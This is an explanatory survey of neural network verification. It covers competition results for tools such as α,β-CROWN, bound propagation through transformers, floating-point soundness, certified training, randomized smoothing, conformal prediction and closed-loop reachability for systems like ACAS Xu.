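| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
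|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Photo classifiers, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Photo classifiers, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

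Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16 but only 123 of 200 for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The number of ReLUs that can switch on or off matters more, and it depends on how much the input may change. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. Having few inputs also helps, because the verifier can then split the inputs. One set has image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and the two leading tools settled 20 of its 21 problems.

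Some properties remain unsettled even with much longer time limits. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness properties of six image classifiers, all trained with methods meant to make them easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it failed to settle 2,994, and these failures took about 35 days of computing. The failure rate was 6.6% for one network and 14.3% for a wider version of it. Kaulen chose 60 of the properties, ranging from easy to unsolved, for the competition, where the winner settled 38. In another set, on traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

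These totals can't be compared with those of earlier years. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 winner settled 2,575 problems, but the regular track then had 16 sets instead of 24. Participants vote each year on which sets to include. Designers also remove problems that have become too easy, or make them harder. For instance, the tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. The two leading tools still settled all 120 problems in the Relusplitter set.

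### Why bounds loosen with depth and attention

Bounds get looser with every layer. Suppose a layer replaces its two inputs with their sum and their difference. Two such layers turn x₁ and x₂ into 2x₁ and 2x₂, so inputs between −1 and 1 lead to values between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. This ratio doubles with each further pair of layers, so after 20 layers the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one. Linear bounds avoid this error, but they add a small error at every unstable ReLU, and later layers can magnify it.

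Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this effect in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They split networks across two graphics processors, and one of their methods used interval arithmetic for some of the bounds inside the network to reduce communication between the processors. On standard digit classifiers, the resulting bounds matched the usual ones almost exactly for a network with two layers, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. A bound that differs by 792 is still correct, but it is too loose to be useful for comparing the scores of two labels.

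*Transformers*, the kind of network behind today's language models, have a further difficulty. A transformer divides its input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its *attention* layers let each token take in information from the others through a weighted average,

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Here vᵢ is the information from token i. Its weight aᵢ comes from a relevance score sᵢ through the *softmax* function,

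aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

which makes the weights add up to 1.

In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies an uncertain value by a fixed weight. In attention, it has to multiply uncertain values by each other to calculate both the scores and the average. If x lies between −1 and 1, x times x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1 because it treats the two factors as unrelated.

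Softmax causes a similar loss. If two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1, each weight can be anything from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6.

Several recent methods are designed to keep such connections. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes all the softmax weights with a shared set of unknowns, which bounds the difference between two weights more tightly. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, instead addresses the products, using linear bounds with adjustable parameters much like the slopes in α,β-CROWN. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction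 Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to refine an over-approximation that is too loose.

More exact shapes tend to take longer to compute with. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) uses zonotopes with extra constraints and binary variables, which can describe softmax better than ordinary zonotopes. Computing bounds with them used to require mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time, so the paper instead uses Lagrangian duality, the idea behind the β multipliers.

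### What has been proved about transformers

The vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of test photographs correctly. The winner's 123 proofs are of local robustness to changes of at most one step out of 255 in each colour value. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many as the larger of these transformers.

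Reports about bigger networks need careful reading, because a verifier can calculate bounds without proving a useful property. It may correctly find that an output lies between −1,000 and 1,000, but that doesn't establish which label wins. In their largest experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights in a single layer. They were measuring memory use, which fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, and did not prove a property of the network. They did prove one for an image classifier whose weights take up 95 megabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the big layer. They also ran ten rounds of branch and bound on one of the competition's transformers, which has about 75,000 parameters. The bounds exactly matched those from a single processor, but they report no verdict on the property.

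Their measurements also suggest that spreading the weights over more processors won't be enough. For one digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes, but the slopes that α,β-CROWN adjusts took up about 1.5 gigabytes. The verifier needs separate slopes for each ReLU in each subproblem, and it works on thousands of subproblems at once.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about GPT-2, but only about its early attention layers. Interpretability researchers usually study what individual parts of a network do on particular inputs. The paper tests whether such a finding also holds for every input in a small neighbourhood. Its experiments on the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers each used five samples and 12 attention units, with eight positions per sample in the second layer. A proof about one attention layer does not determine what the whole model will write. Results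 from small models may also not carry over to larger ones, since linear bounds beat interval arithmetic on small models but did worse on GPT-2.

Other researchers begin with properties that matter to users. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for fairness certificates, partly because swapping a word for a synonym can change a model's prediction. The developers of the verifier NeuralSAT are developing ZonoGPT to over-approximate large GPT models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness.

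Whole replies are harder still to verify, because a language model produces them one token at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible ten-token replies. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to generated text, using temporal formulas that can include probabilities. Any such method has to omit most of the possible replies or treat them in groups.

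*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for a simpler model to analyse. A weighted automaton is a state machine with a number attached to each transition, and mathematicians understand them far better than they understand transformers. But a proof about the automaton applies to the language model only if someone also proves how far the two can differ. Nobody has proved a property of this kind about the replies of a language model in everyday use.

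### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. A computer usually runs it with 32-bit *floating-point* numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and rounds the result of every operation. A proof about the formula can therefore be wrong about the program. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

with x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic f(x) = x, so a verifier can prove that f(x) is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But the next 32-bit number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 every time, and f(x) is always 0.

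Training rarely produces weights like these, but an attacker could insert them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that ordinary trained networks are affected too. They found images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had certified it as robust around them.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors add up long sums in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different outputs on two machines.

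Verifiers also make rounding errors in their own calculations. A verifier can keep the true value between its bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes the bounds slightly looser and takes more computation. PyRAT's developers promise soundness for floating-point arithmetic, but only when the tool runs on a CPU, not a GPU.

Rounding became a practical problem in the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on the machine where a tool had found them, but not on the machine that checked them. They published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed an error of a millionth. The choice hardly affected the winner, but NNV and nnenum swapped places. It mattered more for SobolBox, which searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and reports a proof if it finds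 no violation. The looser rule raised its number of incorrect results from 55 to 437, because other tools' counterexamples became valid and contradicted proofs it had reported.

A tolerance changes the question, so opposite answers can both count as correct. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 and the highest value y can reach is 0.9999995. One tool could prove the property, while another could return a counterexample because its output comes within a millionth of violating it.

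In 2026 Ladner and colleagues therefore ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and required its input to lie exactly inside the permitted region. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to reject a rival's proof. This is a sensible compromise for a contest, but it doesn't establish how the network behaves on a car's processor, which may round differently from the organisers' computer.

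The direct solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding errors. In 2025 Edoardo Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on 912 problems about neural network code in C. The largest network had about 170,000 parameters. On average the tools solved 11% of the problems and gave a wrong verdict on about 3%. For now, engineers mostly have to choose between tools that handle larger networks but ignore rounding and tools that model rounding but rarely finish.

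### Incorrect results and hidden counterexamples

The 2026 competition recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Problems settled | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

These figures include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs, and false proofs are much more dangerous. Agate is an early version by a single developer, David Shriver, who attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 were on the sentence classifiers. It also gave 963 correct answers on that set, but the penalties left it with −3,270 points.

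The organisers can miss false proofs. They usually don't know the right answer, so they count a proof as false only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner, and got the top score for that set. It may have earned that score, but the set's designers had removed nearly all the photographs for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a program that answered "proved" every time would probably have done as well. The designers warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

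Two other sets address this weakness. One consists of 100 logical formulas converted into networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the designer knows which. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results. The other set, *SoundnessBench*, contains networks with counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. SuperSimple, which relies on such an attack, found none. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT seven. α,β-CROWN's developers designed this set, and their tool's only incorrect result of the year was on it.

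Developers can also test a verifier without knowing the correct answers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values at each layer lie inside the limits it calculated. A single value outside them reveals a bug, but even if all the values are inside, the limits could still be wrong for another input.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a proof requires a *certificate*, a record of the argument that a separate and much simpler program can check. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues described a way to produce these certificates for neural networks.

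For branch and bound, the certificate lists the splits and gives a short argument for each final case. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the property was y ≤ 2.5, and y = 2x₁ when both ReLUs are on. The certificate for that case needs only the multiplier 2, because multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2. In a larger network, each case has a longer list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the constraints by them, adds the results and confirms that no violation is possible. It must also confirm that the splits cover every case.

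The checker doesn't depend on how the verifier found the splits or the multipliers. It can use exact fractions, which removes the verifier's rounding errors, and it can be small enough to prove correct in a proof assistant. Such a checker would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, because users would no longer have to trust code that an AI wrote quickly. Lean's kernel already provides this protection for AI-written proofs.

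The size of certificates is one obstacle to using them. α,β-CROWN had to solve 1.1 billion subproblems for the proof about the simulated quadcopter, and a certificate covering all of them would fill about a terabyte even at a kilobyte each. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. A certificate also proves the property only for the network in exact arithmetic, unless it accounts for rounding when the network runs.

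## Training networks for provability and accepting statistical guarantees

Most networks are hard to verify partly because nobody trained them to be verifiable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs on adversarial examples. It labelled 88.7% of the test photographs correctly, and on 72.4% it kept the right label under a strong set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 2/255. Yet the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove the classifier robust on any of the first ten photographs when given 1,000 seconds for each.

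An engineer in this position can either train a different network whose robustness a verifier can prove, or accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

### Putting the worst case into the loss

Training reduces a number called the *loss*, which measures how wrong the network is on an example. For a classifier with two labels, the usual loss is

log(1 + exp(wrong score − right score)).

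If the right label scores 3 and the wrong one 1, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13.

Robust training aims to reduce the highest loss at any input within ε of the training example. Calculating that loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to use an approximation. *Adversarial training* runs an attack and uses the loss at the worst input it finds. This can underestimate the highest loss, because the attack may miss a worse input.

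*Certified training* uses a verifier's bounds instead. Suppose interval arithmetic puts the correct class's score between 1.5 and 4.5 and the wrong class's score between 0 and 2.5. Combining the lowest correct score with the highest wrong one gives a loss of log(1 + e¹), or 1.31, and the true worst-case loss can't exceed this. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this bound, by moving the scores apart or narrowing the intervals. Once the bound falls below log 2, about 0.69, the lowest correct score is above the highest wrong one, which proves that the network is robust around that example.

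### Why loose bounds can train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds can produce worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. They trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bounds. With plain intervals, the verifier could prove robustness for 86.8% of the test images. With the much tighter linear bounds of CROWN, an early form of α,β-CROWN, it could do so for 70.2%.

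They also proved that with a perfect training algorithm, a strictly tighter method could never do worse. The difficulty therefore lies in the training, which follows the slope of the loss and works badly if the loss jumps. CROWN's lower bound on an unstable ReLU is either 0 or the input z, depending on which fits better. If z ranges from −1 to 0.99, CROWN uses 0. If a tiny change in a weight raises the upper limit to 1.01, CROWN switches to z, and the bound's lowest value drops from 0 to −1, which the slope doesn't reflect. Interval bounds have no such jumps. Some of the tighter methods also react more erratically to small changes in the weights, because their bounds combine the weights of many layers.

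Training with intervals also steers the network towards weights for which intervals are fairly tight. But this limits what the network can learn and reduces its accuracy. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss to make tighter bounds usable in training.

### Mixing the two losses

The most successful methods combine an attack with interval bounds. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced MTL-IBP, where IBP stands for "interval bound propagation". Its loss is

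(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds,

with α between 0 and 1. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in α,β-CROWN.) If an attack on the example above finds an input where the right label leads by only 0.8, the loss there is 0.37. With α = 0.1, the mixture is 0.9 × 0.37 + 0.1 × 1.31, or about 0.46.

In practice α can be much smaller. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 in a similar mixture. Standard accuracy rose as they reduced α. The share of images with a proof also rose at first, but then fell sharply because the intervals had too little influence to keep the network verifiable.

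The mixture is not an upper bound on the true worst case, so a low value does not guarantee that the worst case is also low. A complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN produces the proofs after training.

### The price in accuracy

*Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which the label is correct and a verifier also proves local robustness. The table gives both, in that order, as percentages. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs with 200 possible labels.

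| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only (Melis and colleagues) | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| Interval bounds, retuned in 2026 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
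| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet, with a built-in Lipschitz limit | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

AD-CERT trains a network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained one, using interval bounds to keep it verifiable. Its standard accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the adversarially trained network's at ε = 2/255 and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. The gap from ordinary training is larger still, because adversarial training also reduces accuracy, and good ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At 8/255, the networks trained for verifiability mislabel more than 40% of unperturbed images.

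Certified accuracy can understate robustness because it counts a photograph as a failure if the verifier runs out of time. If the undecided photographs are counted as successes, the competition network at 2/255 could be robust on up to 72.6% of all photographs. Its wider version has a certified accuracy of only 60.3% but could be robust on up to 74.6%, so it may well be more robust and simply harder to verify.

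The two retuned rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), in which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched systematically for good training settings. They conclude that progress at larger values of ε has stalled. At 8/255, plain interval training, a 2018 method, comes within half a point of AD-CERT, and repeating the same training with a different random start can change the results by about as much. Melis and colleagues report an average gain of 0.37 points over earlier methods on the photograph tests, which is too small to mean much. The retuned MTL-IBP also beats AD-CERT on TinyImageNet.

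Most published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings using the same test images they report results on. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, to allow a fair comparison, but got worse results when they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images. Their verification runs were also slow, taking 1,311 hours for the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

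### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Another kind of network makes the proof almost free. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* of L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L × d. The limits for individual layers multiply into a limit for the whole network, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains:

L = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

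For an ordinary network, this number is usually too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, L is about a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that bounds for a whole network are often much too loose, and that tighter ones need a closer analysis around each input. Designers therefore hold every layer to L = 1, for example by allowing only weights that rotate the input without stretching it.

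Here distance usually means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If L = 1, moving the input by d changes the gap between two scores by at most √2 × d. The top label therefore stays on top as long as

d < (top score − second score) / √2.

If the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, no change smaller than 0.35 can alter the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate requires only one run of the network. A system could therefore calculate one for every new image while operating, which is not feasible with branch and bound.

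Lipschitz networks used to be small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built them with 1 to 2 billion parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced convolutions, the usual way for a network to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image, which don't stretch distances. At a distance of 1, certified accuracy rose by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. A distance of 1 is still small, because in a photograph with 150,528 colour values, changing every value by one step out of 255 amounts to a distance of 1.5.

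SortNet, listed in the table, uses a Lipschitz limit suited to changes in every pixel. It has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 but the worst of the certified methods on TinyImageNet, so the approach doesn't suit every task. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* raises a more basic problem for language models: attention has to switch sharply from one token to another, and a Lipschitz limit prevents that. The billion-parameter result shows that size alone is no longer the obstacle, but it concerns photographs and doesn't address this problem.

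### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* needs no special network. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing that label.

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each pixel. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the winning label, A, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up, B. An attacker moves the input by a distance r. Because the proof assumes nothing about the network, it must hold for the worst possible network. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that this network separates the inputs labelled A from the rest with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move.

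Only the noise along the direction of the move then matters. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. To give A a probability of pA, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the original input. The move brings the input closer to it by r, so the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

By the same argument, the probability of B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal when r reaches

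R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

and at any smaller distance A still wins. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

Nobody knows pA exactly, so the system has to estimate it from samples, and this caps the radius. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies all get label A. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p^100,000, which is 0.1% when p = 0.99993. At 99.9% confidence, 0.99993 is therefore the most one can claim. Since pB is at most 1 − pA, the formula gives

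R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ,

or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all in agreement. More noise also raises the cap, but it makes the picture harder to recognise.

The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size and design. Jovanović and colleagues note that smoothing scales better than methods based on bounds, but that the extra computation at run time makes it unsuitable for some applications. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, certifying each picture with 100,000 copies would require running the network 3 million times a second. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a car that runs the same network once per picture to save time has no guarantee.

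The 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky draw of noise, and an attacker can't increase it without predicting or controlling the random numbers. In this respect smoothing is much closer to a proof than to a test on typical images.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* addresses a different question: whether the answer is right. Instead of a single label, the system returns a set of labels, and the method promises that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

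P(right label is in the set) ≥ 0.9.

The engineer first collects labelled examples not used in training, called the *calibration data*, and records an error score for each one, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. With 999 examples, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the system returns every label to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.2 for a new picture. If "stop" gets 0.55, "speed limit" 0.30 and "give way" 0.15, the set contains "stop" and "speed limit".

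The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration data, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 900 is 90%. This holds even for a bad network, but a bad network produces large sets, and a set that contains every label is useless to the driver even though it is always right.

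The 90% is an average over all new inputs. If nine in ten pictures are taken during the day, a system could be right on 95% of those and only 45% of the night pictures, and still reach 90% overall. An engineer can calibrate day and night separately, but only for conditions that someone has thought of and collected data for.

The guarantee holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration data. An image classifier calibrated in summer may give the right label a very low probability in fog, so the new error score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. An attacker breaks the assumption by searching for inputs with the highest errors. The prediction set could then miss the right label every time, even though it included the right label for an average of 90% of ordinary pictures.

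A robustness bound can fix part of this. Suppose a verifier or a Lipschitz limit shows that an attack within ε can raise an error score by at most 0.1. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 then restores the 90% guarantee, provided the original pictures still resemble the calibration data. In the example, the set now also includes "give way", so it contains all three labels. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) is part of a growing literature on reducing the drawbacks of such protection. The bound doesn't help with fog, because fog changes a picture by far more than ε.

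Some verifiers also use conformal methods to estimate the range of a network's outputs. Ladner and colleagues describe two, NNV and n2v. NNV's developers say the conformal option scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Roughly, such a method samples inputs at random and bounds the output for nearly all further random inputs, so, like random testing, it can miss a rare counterexample.

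### Comparing the guarantees

| | Proof | Randomized smoothing | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The stated property, such as an unchanged label | The vote returns the same label | The set contains the right label |
| With what probability | Certain, if the trusted base is right | For example, 99.9% for each certificate | For example, 90% on average |
| Over which inputs | Every input in a stated region | Every input within distance R of a given one | New inputs that resemble the calibration data |
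| Cost when running | None for a region verified in advance. For a new image, one run with a Lipschitz limit, or seconds to hours with a verifier | Up to 100,000 runs or more per certificate | One run |
| Size of network | A few million parameters for typical photo classifiers, 138 million for some easy properties, 1 to 2 billion with a Lipschitz limit | Any that one can afford to run thousands of times | Any |

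For a system that constantly sees new images, the first column depends on statistics more than it seems to. New images almost never fall inside a region that has already been proved, so a certified accuracy of 66% on 10,000 test images is only an estimate of how often a proof would succeed on new ones. Like conformal prediction, the estimate assumes that new images resemble the old ones. The ACAS Xu proofs don't need this assumption because they cover whole ranges of distances and speeds, and a Lipschitz network avoids it by calculating a new certificate for each image.

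## Verifying a system with a neural network in its control loop

The ACAS Xu proofs cover ranges of distances and speeds, but each proof applies to a single run of a network. In flight, the system runs a network every second, the aircraft turns, and the turn changes the inputs for the next run. A controller together with the physical system it steers is called a *closed loop*. A network can pass every check on single runs and still cause an accident when it operates in a closed loop.

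Property 3, for example, forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second would always satisfy this property, but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would keep flying towards the intruder.

### ACAS Xu with moving aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks keep two aircraft apart. Their assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows all advice immediately, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. A near-collision occurs when they come within 500 feet of each other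 horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran searched backwards from the near-collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until they reached a permitted starting state or had no states left. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, so they only had to run the networks on grid points and didn't need bounds on the networks' outputs.

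Within a minute, the search found near-collisions, which also happened when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one, a faster intruder comes up from behind while the protected aircraft is already moving out of its path. The system orders a turn back into that path, causing a near-collision that would not otherwise have happened. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles are directly behind the aircraft, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause.

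Random simulation rarely finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there was about one near-collision in 21 million encounters.

In 32 minutes of computing, Bak and Tran proved the system safe for a protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. However, the proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, and it checks the positions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,100 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The networks also come from an early prototype, and later versions may not have the same faults.

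### Reachability

Most tools for *reachability* analysis work forwards from the set of all permitted starting states. They bound the network's outputs for that set, often by bound propagation, then calculate where those outputs could take the physical system. They repeat this for each time step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, every run from a permitted starting state is safe for the period the analysis covers.

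The difficulty is that each step starts from a set that is already too large. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, between −1 and 1, and a network with two ReLUs steers it back:

next x = x + u, where u = ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x).

Here u always equals −0.5x, so the true distance halves at every step. The table shows the ranges that two approximate methods calculate when they start each step from the previous range.

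| Method | Range of x after 1 step | Range of x after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |
| Linear bounds | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Exact | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

Interval arithmetic again loses the connection between x and u, so it includes the impossible case of a car at 1 being steered further out. Linear bounds keep the connection except for a small error at each ReLU, and splitting the starting range at zero would remove that error.

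Rotation also enlarges the sets, much as layers of sums and differences do in a deep network. If a tool stores the possible positions as an upright square, its width doubles with every two 45-degree turns.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four reachability tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons (ReLUs or similar units). The number of state variables, such as positions, speeds and angles, ranges from two to 12. Some of the results were:

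| System | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | Proved by all four tools |
| Quadcopter holding a set height | 12 | Proved by two tools |
| Simple model of an aeroplane | 12 | Refuted by three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advisory | Proved for some starting states, refuted for others |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proved by one tool, for a smaller set of starting states |
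| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Not solved |

Together, the tools settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks, though for vertical collision avoidance they considered only one fixed pilot response at a time. CORA proved the quadcopter property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting region 100 times narrower in each of the six variables that varied, which is a trillionth of the volume.

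The training method greatly affected verification time on a benchmark in which a robot has to avoid an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one that its developers had trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The docking benchmark shows that the number of state variables isn't the only obstacle. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Its fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the closest starting point is 0.403, so an over-approximation that adds more than 0.007 metres per second there breaks the proof. CORA's computed set "explodes over time", although its simulations look stable. JuliaReach succeeded with the range of starting speeds halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the unusual non-linear form of the speed limit.

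Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply branch and bound to the whole run at once. Their tool, CLIPPER, combines the network and the equations of motion for all time steps into one calculation. It can split on a neuron at any step, or on the state partway through a run, for instance by separating runs in which the car is left of centre at step 15 from the rest. With the same number of splits, allowing splits partway through a run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

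CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problems based on the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks, compared with eight for CORA. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties and failed on the quadcopter and the docking spacecraft. The other four properties were false, and those problems counted as solved if the tool calculated the reachable sets. These results can't be compared directly with those from the 2026 competition, because Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with discrete steps.

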